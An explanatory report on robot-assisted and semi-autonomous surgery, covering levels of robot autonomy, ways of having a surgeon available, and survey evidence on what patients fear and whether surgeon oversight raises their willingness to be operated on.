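# Unexpected events in robot-assisted surgery: what patients fear, and whether a human surgeon should have to stand by

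## What do surgical robots do today, and what does it mean to have a surgeon on standby?

In robot-assisted surgery, a surgeon moves a set of controls, and mechanical arms copy the movements with small instruments inside the patient's body. Surgeons use these robots to remove gallbladders, wombs and prostates, among many other uses. They carried out more than 3.1 million procedures worldwide in 2025 with the best-known system, the da Vinci from the American company Intuitive, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*. The surgeon controls a da Vinci throughout. Some other surgical robots already perform single steps by themselves, and engineers are working on machines that could do a whole operation.

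The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a robot is removing a gallbladder and a clip slips off the small artery it has cut, the one that feeds the organ. Blood soon hides its source. Somebody has to press on the vessel, clear the blood away, find the source and close it, and if that fails, open the abdomen. With a da Vinci, the operating surgeon starts on this at once, using instruments that are already inside the patient. If the robot was placing the clips by itself, a surgeon who is watching must first see the trouble, stop the robot and take the controls. If no surgeon was watching, either the robot deals with the bleeding or someone has to come.

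### How a console-controlled robot works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the sale of medical devices in the United States. Its guide for patients and doctors, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, describes a machine with three parts. The surgeon sits at a console, which shows a three-dimensional picture from an endoscope, a thin camera inside the body. A cart beside the patient has three or four hinged arms that hold the camera and the instruments. Another cart carries supporting equipment, such as the light source, the pumps for rinsing and suction, and the unit that supplies current for electrosurgery.

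The patient is usually under general anaesthetic. The surgeon makes a few small cuts for the instruments, then directs the arms from the console, as MedlinePlus' *Robotic surgery* explains. The software may scale the movements down, so that a large motion of the hand becomes a small motion of the scissors, but it does not initiate any movements. The FDA says the device is "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control.

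According to Allina Health, an American hospital group, the surgeon works with an assistant surgeon at the bedside, nurses, anaesthetists and specialised technicians, and the console is usually a few feet away in the same room. Everyone can follow the camera's picture on a screen, so in the gallbladder case the assistant may see the blood as soon as the surgeon does. A review of operating-room teamwork, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), notes that moving the surgeon away from the bedside affects relations with the rest of the team, especially with closed consoles like the da Vinci's. The surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still responsible for the patient's safety.

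The few feet also matter in practice, because a surgeon at a separate console normally sits outside the sterile field, the zone around the patient that staff keep free of germs, and must put on a sterile gown and gloves before touching the wound. Some designs avoid this; one FDA device classification covers a robot whose surgeon and main controls can be inside the sterile field. To reach the operating site by hand, the team may also have to detach the robot's arms from the patient, which surgeons call undocking. If the team abandons the robot and finishes by open or ordinary keyhole surgery, that is called a conversion. Undocking and conversion are routine for a team that has practised them, but they require people in the room who know how to do them.

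### From steering to supervising

A semi-autonomous surgical robot performs some steps itself while a surgeon supervises, and an autonomous one plans and performs a whole procedure without a surgeon steering it. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed a scale for the many levels between full steering by a surgeon and full autonomy. They modelled it on the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

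| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's movements | The da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the movement | "Virtual fixtures", software limits on where an instrument can go |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a particular task and the robot carries it out | Stitching along a line that the surgeon has marked |
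| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot works out a way to do the task, and the surgeon selects or approves it | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None in use; the analogy is a trainee operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human | None in use; "science fiction" in 2017 |

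Levels 0 and 1 are robot-assisted surgery, levels 2 and 3 are semi-autonomous, and levels 4 and 5 are autonomous. A qualified doctor still supervises a level 4 robot, so autonomous surgery need not be unattended. People tend to confuse the two, and much of the disagreement about standby surgeons depends on this distinction. A level 5 robot can operate without a human, but no level on the scale determines whether a hospital should still have a surgeon close by.

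Other papers number the levels differently, so the same robot can seem more or less autonomous than it is. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) starts its scale at 1, so a da Vinci is at level 1 there and at level 0 in the table. It puts the TSolution One at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts robotic bone milling at level 4 because the robot cuts tissue by itself while the surgeon supervises. Level 3 seems to fit better, because the surgeon has checked the plan before the milling starts and the robot then has to follow it accurately, which is hard engineering but involves little medical judgement.

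### What patients can meet in late 2026

The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, on an FDA meeting in December 2026. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in the FDA's records up to December 2023, of which 42 worked only under the surgeon's continuous control. Four could carry out a preprogrammed task, and three could draw up a plan for the individual patient. None reached level 4 autonomy. Only 19 of the 49, including all three planning robots, came with data from clinical testing.

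Those three mill bone, take samples from the prostate with a needle, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The AquaBeam, one of the four at level 2, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. *Surgery 4.0* adds examples that don't fit the usual idea of a robot. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery for brain tumours, a robotic platform delivers a planned dose of radiation while the clinician supervises. So patients already undergo semi-autonomous surgery, and some kinds have been in use for years, though many patients probably never think of it that way.

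In most of these uses, the target stays fairly still. A surgeon can scan a thigh bone, plan the cut and expect to find the bone as it was on the scan. But a gallbladder is soft and shifts when an instrument pulls on it, and its vessels do not always run where textbooks show them.

The automation that the FDA has allowed in abdominal surgery is more modest. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) gives an example from the agency's files, the Maestro robot from Moon Surgical. Its software recognises the surgical instruments in the picture and moves the camera by itself to keep a chosen one in the centre. The first surgical robot that the FDA cleared, in 1993, was also a device for positioning the camera, as Lee and colleagues recount. The Maestro's camera function does no cutting or clipping. A mistake could still matter, since a camera that is following an instrument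 may be pointing away from a bleed, but the surgeon is still operating and is likely to notice.

Nobody has yet shown a robot doing an entire soft-tissue operation by itself on a living patient. A Johns Hopkins system completed the main steps of gallbladder removal on eight organs outside the body. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, points out that living patients add bleeding, moving tissue and a whole team responding to events. He reports that, as of September 2026, the more advanced demonstrations were confined to animals and to tissue outside the body. Hospitals cannot yet buy a robot that removes gallbladders autonomously, so any requirement for a standby surgeon during that operation would apply only to future machines.

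### Five ways of having a surgeon available

"There will be a surgeon" can describe very different situations. Most fit one of five arrangements, which differ in what has to happen before a surgeon can treat a bleeding artery.

With a *surgeon at the controls*, no one has to take over when something unexpected happens. The surgeon has made every movement so far, knows what the last one was, and makes the next. Hospitals use the da Vinci this way.

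A *supervising surgeon in the room* watches the robot continuously and can stop or overrule it. With the TSolution One, for example, the robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. If something goes wrong, the surgeon has to notice it and take over, but has seen the operation up to that point. Lee and colleagues observe that today's level 2 and level 3 robots all depend on a surgeon to review and decide what the machine will do, and the makers rely on this to keep the risk down.

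A *standby surgeon in the building* has agreed to come when called, but is not operating or watching the operation, and may be seeing other patients or doing paperwork. A person or an alarm must first detect that the operation is in trouble. The surgeon must then reach the room, find out what has happened, put on sterile clothing and begin. The term "standby" does not specify how long this takes, or whether the surgeon is used to that operation or that robot.

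A *remote surgeon able to take over* sits at a console elsewhere, connected to the robot over a network. The technique comes from telesurgery, in which a surgeon performs the whole operation remotely, often from hundreds of miles away. *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (Kelly, 2026) describes telesurgery as advancing abroad while American companies still prepare for it. The FDA's draft guidance of September 2026 counts any console outside the patient's operating room as remote, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, so a surgeon across the corridor would qualify. A remote surgeon can operate only through the robot's arms, not by hand.

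The last of the five arrangements is *no surgeon, but a plan to transfer the patient*. Staff on site can stop the robot, try to slow the bleeding, give fluids or blood and send the patient to a hospital that has a surgeon. This would be reckless in a city hospital, and the case for it comes from places where the alternative is no operation. Agler says telesurgery and AI-guided devices might bring specialised care to places without experts, including remote locations and military bases near the front. Medmarc reports that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds medical research, will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on related projects, including robots to treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

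Hospitals can combine these arrangements. In telesurgery, a surgeon in another city controls the robot, and a standby surgeon might also be near the patient. A patient can therefore need a local backup surgeon even with a level 0 robot, which makes no decisions of its own, if the surgeon controlling it is too far away to walk over.

### Three kinds of unexpected event

An unexpected event is anything during an operation that departs from the plan and may harm the patient. Which standby arrangement is good enough depends a great deal on the kind of event.

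A machine fault, or malfunction, is a failure of the robot's hardware, software, power or connection. The FDA says that most of the reports it receives about robot-assisted surgery are of malfunctions, such as broken components or a lost image, and that these generally involve no injury. If a fault stops the arms while they are inside a patient, the team needs someone in the room who can undock the robot and finish the operation another way. A remote surgeon can do little more than give advice over a loudspeaker, because the failed robot was their only means of operating.

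The patient's body can present surprises even when the robot works perfectly. An artery may be in an unusual place, an earlier operation may have left scar tissue, or a vessel may tear under gentle handling. Human surgeons meet these problems all the time. Agler lists failure to adapt to unusual anatomy or to an unexpected state of the patient as a separate risk of autonomous systems. A remote surgeon could help in these cases, provided that the arms still respond and instruments can solve the problem through small cuts.

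Only a robot that makes its own decisions can make a wrong one, so this risk does not arise with a da Vinci, which the surgeon controls. Suppose an autonomous robot's software mistakes the main bile duct, which drains the liver, for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder, and clips it. This could happen with working equipment and ordinary anatomy. Agler warns that the machine may carry out such an error before anyone can interrupt it, that people with little to do lose track of the patient's state, and that clinicians may defer to the system even when it is wrong. This sort of event is probably the hardest for a standby surgeon, because the staff may see no reason to call for help. They would notice a robot arm that stopped working or a pool of blood, but a clip on the wrong duct looks much like a clip on the right one, and only someone who has been following the anatomy closely is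 likely to object.

Any of these could cause the same artery to bleed. The device that applies the clips may have jammed, the artery may have run where nobody expected it, or the software may have mistaken it for something else. The bleeding has to stop first, whatever the cause, but the cause matters a good deal minutes later, when the surgeon who has come to help must decide whether to let the robot carry on.

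## What do patients fear when they imagine something going wrong?

Patients mostly fear that the machine will fail and that nobody will fix the problem in time. The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with 50 recent surgical patients in Nashville, Tennessee, reported in *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026). Just over half were willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, and all of them expected a surgeon to be physically present. Surveys of the general public are larger but harder to interpret, because many respondents think today's robots already operate alone.

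### Fifty interviews at Vanderbilt

The researchers identified 25,056 eligible patients, all adults who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center within about three years. They emailed 572 of them and followed up with as many as five phone calls. Sixty-one consented and 50 gave an interview. Wu and colleagues report a participation rate of 9.7% without giving the denominator (50 out of 572 is 8.7%), but either way about nine in ten of the people they approached did not take part. People willing to spend up to an hour on a video call about surgical robots for a $50 gift card are probably more interested in the robots than most patients are. Two-thirds of the participants had a college degree.

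Each interview began with a short explanation of today's robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, so participants knew what sort of machine they were judging. But the interviewers also listed several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, which probably made the answers more favourable to the robots. They avoided the term "AI" throughout.

Overall, 56% said they were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The other 44% includes people who were "somewhat willing", which the researchers counted as low willingness.

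Patients' willingness depended on what the robot would control. For instruments, 46% were highly willing according to the paper's abstract, and 43% according to its results section. (43% of 50 patients is not a whole number, so perhaps somebody left the question blank.) That difference is small compared with the drop to 14% for decisions that could leave the patient disabled.

Many of these patients, then, would let a robot hold the instruments, but few would let it make the most serious decisions. Some steps of an operation involve both. To clip a duct during gallbladder removal, a robot working by itself has to choose the duct as well as close the clip, and choosing the wrong one can injure the patient for life. It isn't obvious whether these patients would accept such a robot.

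Wu and colleagues also asked, in separate questions, how much control the surgeon and the robot should each have. Nearly everyone wanted the surgeon to have a high level of control over everything, but 38% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over the instruments, so many people wanted both. People were less willing to involve a robot in more serious operations. One woman was content to have a robot help remove an appendix but "a little shaky" about a triple bypass.

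Participants wanted a surgeon in the room, without exception. Even when the robot was doing the work, they expected their surgeon to stay actively involved, adapt to changes during the operation and step in if necessary. They were describing a supervising surgeon, so a remote surgeon or one on standby elsewhere in the building would not meet this expectation.

Some of the same people could see a possible drawback to demanding that a surgeon stand by. One 53-year-old woman worried about a computer glitch and said she would be less comfortable if a robot did the whole operation. But she had travelled four hours to reach her hospital, and she liked the idea that small hospitals might one day buy such robots so people could have surgery in their own town.

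### What they want to know before they agree

The researchers read out 18 topics and asked which ones a patient would need to hear about before giving consent. Almost all respondents (98%) wanted to know how the robot would be used. The next most common choices were the risk of unexpected complications (88%) and the team's experience with robot-assisted surgery (86%). Fewer (74%) wanted to know how the surgeon would fix a failure of the robot, and the same share wanted to hear about alternatives to the robot and about its level of autonomy. Sixty percent wanted to hear about the limits of what the robot can do, and 22% about payments to the company that made it.

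High percentages are to be expected because it is easy to say yes to a topic, and the gap between 88% and 74% is only seven people. The open answers are more useful. Participants assumed that any technology can fail, and they wanted to hear the contingency plan. They asked about the robot's rates of success, failure and malfunction, its testing and maintenance standards, and how many years it had been in service, because they didn't want to be among the first people it operated on. Several compared the robot to a trainee, saying that if a surgeon has to mention that a junior doctor will do part of the operation, the surgeon should mention the machine as well.

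The 18 topics did not include where the surgeon would be during the operation. Perhaps the researchers, like their patients, assumed that the surgeon would be in the room. If hospitals ever offer semi-autonomous surgery with a surgeon on call, that would be the first thing to tell patients, since everyone in this study would otherwise have expected the surgeon to be present.

### A broken machine, a rigid one, and a surgeon who cannot take over

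The fears in these interviews fall into three groups: that the machine will fail, that it will be unable to adapt to the patient, and that the surgeon will be unable to take over. Three surveys of the public help to show how common each fear is, though none used a representative sample.

Elhadi, Abdullahi and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, surveyed 508 residents of the United Arab Emirates, recruited in hospitals, in shopping malls and online. Almost a third worked in medicine or health care. Khonsur, Bahabri and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Public Perception, Misconceptions, Fears, and Attitudes about Robotic Surgery*, collected 445 responses in Saudi Arabia, mainly through social media. They date their fieldwork to the second half of 2025 in one place and, impossibly, from September 2023 to March 2023 in another,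 so their exact figures are not very reliable. In the United Kingdom, Brar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic surgery: public perceptions and current misconceptions*, analysed 216 responses gathered through their own social media accounts in 2021.

The best-supported fear, by far, is that the machine will fail. In the Emirates, 71% of respondents were concerned about a malfunction during surgery, well ahead of any other worry. In an earlier Saudi survey cited by Khonsur and colleagues, the figure was 62%. In the UK, concerns about safety, including malfunctions, were the main reason people gave for feeling uncomfortable with robot-assisted surgery. The Nashville patients, reasoning from how the devices they use every day break, spoke of short circuits, power cuts, lost internet connections and hackers.

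People can be afraid of a robot without expecting it to fail. In the Saudi survey, 46% said they would be afraid if a robot were involved in their surgery, but only 18% agreed that robotic surgery has a high chance of failure, so at least a quarter of respondents were afraid without believing that failure was likely. Most respondents gave a neutral answer about the chance of failure, and they may not have known how likely it was.

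*The robot cannot adapt.* One British respondent said that a robot "would just apply a default setting to everyone", whereas a surgeon could adapt to difficulties. The Nashville patients meant something similar when they said they had less confidence in the robot for complex procedures. Nobody can say how common this fear is, because patients raised it in their own words and the UAE and Saudi studies didn't include it in their lists. The fear is reasonable for a robot that removes a gallbladder by itself, but misplaced for a da Vinci, which a surgeon controls.

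*The surgeon cannot take over.* Patients imagined two ways this could happen. The fault might develop so fast that it would be "too late for the surgeon to correct", as the woman who had travelled four hours put it. Or the surgeon might be present but no longer have the skill to take over. If the robot has done everything up to that point, a 46-year-old woman asked, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Wu and colleagues think the worry about lost skill is justified, and cite a study of doctors who became worse at finding bowel growths without AI after working with it.

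The closest measure of this fear is the 47% of UAE respondents who were concerned about reduced involvement of human surgical skills. That wording could cover a surgeon who is absent, out of practice, or merely doing less. Brar and colleagues asked more precisely whether people would be comfortable if the surgeon controlling the robot were farther away. With the surgeon outside the room, 43% were comfortable and 32% were not. With the surgeon in another hospital, 24% were comfortable and 51% were not, and with the surgeon in another country, 18% were comfortable and 63% were not. Distance doesn't make a robot more likely to break, so these people were probably thinking about what the surgeon could do if it did. Many respondents also doubted that a surgeon could intervene at all during robotic surgery, and seemed unaware that conversion was possible.

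Malfunction tops the surveys partly because researchers put it on the list, where people will tick a short, familiar word. In hour-long conversations, people went on to discuss what would happen after the malfunction and whether the surgeon could deal with it. So the 71% in the Emirates probably includes many people who would worry much less about a broken robot if they knew a capable surgeon was beside it.

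A survey in Germany complicates the ranking. In *Surgical Preferences and Fears Misconceptions*, Hirtsiefer and colleagues gave questionnaires to 339 visitors at a urology department's open day. 41% feared that the surgeon would lack skill with the robot, and 39% feared a malfunction. These visitors were unusually keen on the technology (71% preferred robotic surgery), and perhaps people who trust the robot worry more about the surgeon using it.

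### Who people think is operating

All of these figures are harder to use because respondents don't have the same machine in mind. Jauniaux, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *From expectations to experiences*, reviewed 18 studies of patients and the public and found that between 10% and 30% of participants believed the robot was completely autonomous. Two studies of patients give a fuller picture of what people imagine. Al Dihan, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery*, questioned 304 people at surgical clinics in Saudi Arabia. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients at a Los Angeles hospital, most of them at a first consultation.

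| Who answered | What they believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UAE residents (Elhadi and colleagues) | Anything other than "a surgeon at a control unit operates the arms", including "I don't know" | 62% |
| Saudi residents (Khonsur and colleagues) | No human is involved during the operation | 20%, with another 22% unsure |
| Saudi clinic patients (Al Dihan and colleagues) | The robot operates while a trained surgeon stands by | 34% |
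| Saudi clinic patients (Al Dihan and colleagues) | The robot follows its software and no surgeon is in the operating theatre | 9% |
| German open-day visitors (Hirtsiefer and colleagues) | At least one of several mistaken ideas | 38% |
| Los Angeles spine patients (Watkins and colleagues) | A robot can perform most or all of the surgery | 69% |

The shares vary so much mainly because the researchers counted different things as mistakes. The German figure includes anyone who took "R2D2" for a real urology robot. The spine patients said how much of the surgery a robot "can" perform, and some may have meant that it does the physical work while the surgeon makes the decisions. A fair estimate seems to be that about one person in five believes no human takes part, and at least as many are unsure.

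Having heard of robotic surgery doesn't seem to clear up confusion about how independently the robot acts. In *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty Among Orthopaedic Outpatient Attendees*, an Irish survey of 117 people, those who had heard of it rated the robot's independence at 4.6 out of 10 and those who had not rated it at 4.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Even among medical students in Oman, only 29% said the surgeon operates the robotic arms (*Medical students' perceptions and curriculum preferences for robotic surgery in Oman*). McDermott, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), who studied young adults in the UK, blamed stereotyped images of robots in the media (*Gender differences in understanding and acceptance of robot-assisted surgery*).

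A third of the Saudi clinic patients believed that it was already normal practice for a robot to operate while a surgeon stands by. About as many (35%) knew that the surgeon controls the robot's arms.

As a result, when researchers ask about robot-assisted surgery, a good part of their sample answers about autonomous surgery. If people who think no human is involved say they fear a malfunction, they are picturing an unattended machine going wrong inside them, which is a much bigger worry than a da Vinci losing its camera image in front of a full surgical team. The 71% in the Emirates mixes the two, and Elhadi and colleagues don't report fear of malfunction separately for people who understood the robot and people who didn't.

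Misinformed people seem warier of robotic surgery. In the German survey, 57% of those with mistaken ideas preferred it, against 81% of those without. (That paper's age figures can't all be right, because it gives the visitors who preferred conventional surgery an average age of 27 but lists 44% of them as pensioners.) The difference was much smaller in the Emirates, where 35% of people who understood the robot preferred it, against 32% of the rest. Understanding made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for other factors, including how safe people thought the robot was. Brar and colleagues had respondents read a short passage about robot-assisted surgery. Comfort rose slightly, but the median stayed at 7 out of 10, and the researchers admit that the passage read like persuasion.

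Explaining who holds the controls is honest and probably helps somewhat, but it would leave much of the fear in place. It would be the wrong reassurance for semi-autonomous surgery, because the robot would do some steps itself. If autonomous robots arrive, the views of people who now mistakenly think the da Vinci operates by itself may be a better guide to public opinion than the views of people who know a surgeon controls it.

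### Is it the word "robot"?

The word "robot" has a long history in science fiction and could itself cause some of the fear. Muaddi, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Fear of innovation* (2022) with 362 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person read two short descriptions, one of ordinary keyhole surgery and one of an alternative, which the researchers randomly assigned to be either "robotic surgery" or a "novel surgical technology". Respondents then reported what they feared about the outcome of each operation, which one they would choose, how likely they thought an error was and how much they trusted the surgeon.

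The two labels produced the same pattern of answers, so the researchers pooled the groups. Overall, 78% feared the outcomes of robotic surgery more, while 15% feared those of keyhole surgery more, and 64% would have chosen keyhole. Jauniaux and colleagues also report that 72% thought an error more likely with the robot, although slight majorities rated the surgeon who used it as more competent and more trustworthy.

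The researchers randomly assigned only the label. With about 180 people in each group, the study could have missed a difference of five or even ten percentage points, so the word may still have a small effect. The large gap between robotic and keyhole surgery comes from people comparing two descriptions, and it depends on how those descriptions were worded. The fear questions also concerned recovery after the operation rather than a crisis during it. Still, the result suggests that people distrust an unfamiliar method whatever its name. If so, a hospital would gain little by calling its robot something else.

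In a Canadian experiment that Jauniaux and colleagues describe, however, words of praise such as "state of the art" and "innovative" made patients more likely to choose robot-assisted surgery, regardless of the clinical evidence. "Innovative" sounds like a recommendation in a way that "novel" does not, although the two words mean nearly the same thing.

### Patients with a real choice

Online volunteers have no tumour, no surgeon they have met and no date for an operation. In the Emirates, 31% of respondents said they would decline robot-assisted surgery even if it were the only treatment available, but it is easy to refuse a hypothetical operation in a shopping mall. Some of them would surely decide otherwise if they were ill, though nobody has followed them to find out.

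Real patients also have a doctor's advice, which seems to matter a lot. Only 26% of Khonsur and colleagues' respondents would prefer robotic surgery for most or all operations, but 62% would choose it if their own physician recommended it. The Nashville patients also said that their surgeon's recommendation would be critical. Knowing someone who has had robot-assisted surgery may also make people more likely to prefer it. In the UAE survey, 60% of the 47 people who knew such a patient preferred it, compared with 32% of those who didn't.

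The spine patients in Los Angeles were closer to a real decision than the other groups discussed here, and they were much calmer. Watkins and colleagues asked them to choose between two operations by surgeons they trusted, identical except that one used a robot. Of the 116 patients, 73% had no preference and 11% wanted no robot, even though most of the patients thought a robot could do most or all of the work. Part of the contrast with Muaddi and colleagues' volunteers must come from the question, because the spine patients could answer that it depended on other factors, while the volunteers' answers all favored one method or the other.

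Satisfaction after surgery is a poorer guide to what patients fear. Jauniaux and colleagues report that between 85% and 98% of patients in the relevant studies saw benefits from their robot-assisted operation, but those figures exclude anyone frightened enough to refuse one.

The Nashville participants fall somewhere in between. They knew what it is like to have an operation, but the robot was hypothetical, and none of them had to sign a consent form at the end of the call. The calm answers from Los Angeles don't show how patients would feel about a standby surgeon either, because those patients were imagining an operation by a surgeon they trusted, and a standby surgeon might be a stranger.

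## Does a surgeon's oversight make people more willing to be operated on by a robot?

Surveys suggest that people are more willing to be operated on by a robot when a surgeon oversees it. When researchers describe several versions of an operation, people prefer the ones in which a surgeon controls the robot and is in the room. In a Dutch study, willingness was a point lower on a five-point scale when the surgeon operated the robot from somewhere else. What people think the surgeon is there for is much less clear, and nobody seems to have tested how willing they are when a surgeon is on call but not watching.

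### When the robot acts by itself

*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It surveyed 1,221 American adults on Mechanical Turk in October 2020, paying them 25 cents each. Respondents first read definitions of three kinds of robot. A "surgical extender" such as the da Vinci is controlled by the surgeon and does nothing independently. A "semiautonomous" robot gives the surgeon guidance based on the patient's information, but it also does nothing without the surgeon's input. An "autonomous" robot performs tasks "without direct interaction with the surgeon".

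People were clearly more favourable to the first two robots than to the third. But the second robot only advises, so it isn't semi-autonomous in the usual sense. In effect, the researchers compared two robots that a surgeon controls with one that a surgeon doesn't, and left out robots that carry out some steps under supervision. Their definition of autonomous surgery also doesn't specify whether a surgeon is watching, so some respondents may have pictured a surgeon standing by and others no surgeon in the room.

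Shen and colleagues examined what lay behind these attitudes using a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions in which several survey questions together measure one underlying opinion. How favourable people were was predicted by their opinions on whether they would lose time because of the robot (coefficient 0.71, where 0 means no relationship), whether it was physically safe (0.61) and whether it was reliable (0.53). Together these three opinions accounted for 62% of the variation in attitudes. Usefulness and the disapproval of friends and family had no clear effect. The researchers conclude that worries about safety and reliability are the main reason people view autonomous robots less favourably.

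That may well be true, but the model is weak evidence for it. A statistic called Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same opinion. Shen and colleagues count anything below 0.5 as low. Their safety questions scored 0.22 and their reliability questions 0.26, so it is unclear what either set measured. Answers to the questions about time were consistent (0.75), and time was also the strongest predictor, although the researchers write in their summary that it had no significant impact.

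A second problem is that the model shows only that people who think surgical robots are safe tend to like them. To explain the drop, the researchers would have to show that the same people rated the autonomous robot lower because they thought it was less safe than the da Vinci, and they don't report that analysis.

Two smaller findings suggest that the public may be warier than this sample. More educated people were more positive about the autonomous robot, and three-quarters of the respondents had a degree. People who rated their health as poor were also less keen on it, and they are more likely to need an operation.

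Two other surveys from the same period give percentages, though they seem to disagree. In *Public Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Medicine*, Stai, Heller and colleagues (2020) surveyed 264 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair and found that 55% were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. But the visitors trusted an AI's diagnosis about as much as a doctor's, and 94% would have paid for an AI to review their scans. Stai and colleagues also report that 88% "mistakenly" believed partially autonomous surgery was already happening, though this belief was arguably correct because robots were already milling bone by then.

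In *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*, Jain and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) found that 472 of 750 Europeans (63%) were comfortable with fully autonomous surgical robots. This differs less from the result at the fair than it appears to, because 196 of the 472 were only "slightly" comfortable, and without them the figure is 37%. The sample was also young, with more than four in five respondents aged 35 or under, while the median age at the fair was 45.

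Jain and Fosch-Villaronga also asked the same people about medical supervision during autonomous surgery, and the favourable share rose from 63% to 88%. This increase does not reliably measure the value of a supervising surgeon, because the first question already covered operations in which surgeons "only supervised". Some of the 63% may therefore have had a supervisor in mind. The researchers also describe the second question in two ways, as measuring comfort and as asking whether people preferred some supervision. Someone can prefer supervision and still be uncomfortable with the operation. The safest reading is that a large majority would rather have a supervisor than not.

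### When the surgeon is somewhere else

A surgeon at a da Vinci console is both in control and in the room, so a comparison with an unattended robot can't show which of the two matters. *Exploring Factors Influencing Patients Willingness to Consent to (Robotic-Assisted) Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Lemmens, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, partly separates them. Between December 2024 and February 2025, 305 people living in the Netherlands imagined that they had broken a hip in a bicycle accident and needed a replacement. They read illustrated descriptions of five ways of doing the operation, in random order. In every version the surgeon was highly experienced and the hospital was state of the art.

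After each description, respondents rated how willing they would be to have the operation and how comfortable and safe they would feel. Lemmens averaged the three answers into a willingness score from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. At the end, respondents picked the version they would want for themselves.

| Who operates | Where the surgeon is | Willingness | Trust | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
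| Surgeon, by hand | In the room | 3.94 | 3.94 | 6% |
| Surgeon, using a robot | In the room | 4.00 | 4.12 | 19% |
| Surgeon, using a robot, with a technician | In the room | 3.97 | 4.10 | 62% |
| Robot, with a surgeon supervising | In the room | 3.37 | 3.73 | 13% |
| Surgeon, using a robot remotely | Elsewhere | 3.02 | 3.50 | Under 1% |

Using a robot made no real difference to respondents' willingness to have the operation when a surgeon was present and in control. Willingness fell by 0.63 when the robot operated by itself with a surgeon present to supervise, and by 0.98 when a surgeon controlled the robot from another location. These respondents were therefore more willing to have a supervised robot operate by itself than to have a surgeon operate remotely.

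For a robot that a surgeon controls, the surgeon's presence added about a point. That difference also reflects remote surgery's dependence on a network connection that can fail. The wording may have contributed too. Lemmens introduced the remote surgeon's control with "Despite not being physically present", which suggests a defect, while the text about the supervised robot mentioned "human oversight for safety". Still, the direction of the effect is probably right, because comfort also fell with distance in the British survey by Brar and colleagues, which worded its questions differently.

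Lemmens didn't include a version in which the robot operates by itself with no surgeon in the room, so the study can't show how much a surgeon's presence added to people's willingness to have that kind of surgery. Without the surgeon, willingness might have dropped from 3.37 to 2, or hardly at all. Comparing willingness with and without a surgeon present matters most for deciding whether one should have to stand by.

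The sample probably overstates how willing people are to accept the more advanced methods. Lemmens recruited people through LinkedIn, the university and word of mouth, and 78% had at least a bachelor's degree. Men made up 61% of the sample, and they were more willing than women to accept the autonomous and remote versions.

On average, people were more willing to have surgery by hand than by a supervised robot, yet 39 people made the robot their first choice and only 17 chose the surgeon working by hand. This is probably because opinions about surgery by hand clustered around "agree", while opinions about the supervised robot varied much more (standard deviations of about 0.66 and 1.05, estimated from the confidence intervals). Hardly anyone objected to an ordinary operation, but few preferred it to one with a robot. The supervised robot put many people off but strongly appealed to a minority.

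Adding a technician to manage the robot and fix technical problems left willingness unchanged, but 62% picked that version as their favourite. It seems that most people will choose the operation with an extra person on hand when the two are otherwise the same, even if they would have agreed to either. The same could easily happen with a standby surgeon. Support would be overwhelming if people were asked whether they would like one, but going without one might make little difference to whether they would consent.

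An extra person can also make people nervous. Of the 108 respondents who commented on the technician's role, 37% called it essential and 30% found the technician's expertise reassuring, but 21% had concerns. One person wrote that it was "deeply worrying that a technician is needed" because it showed that the technology was immature. Others thought it would be enough to have a technician on standby elsewhere in the hospital. No one in these studies came closer to giving an opinion on standby, and these comments were about the technician, not the surgeon.

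### What people want the surgeon for

A surgeon's oversight could reassure patients because the surgeon could rescue them if something goes wrong, make the important decisions, or answer for the result afterwards. Patients may also simply want a human there, preferably one they have met. These motives call for different arrangements. A patient who wants someone who can rescue them might accept a capable stranger in the next room, but that stranger would do little for a patient who wants a familiar doctor or a human making each decision.

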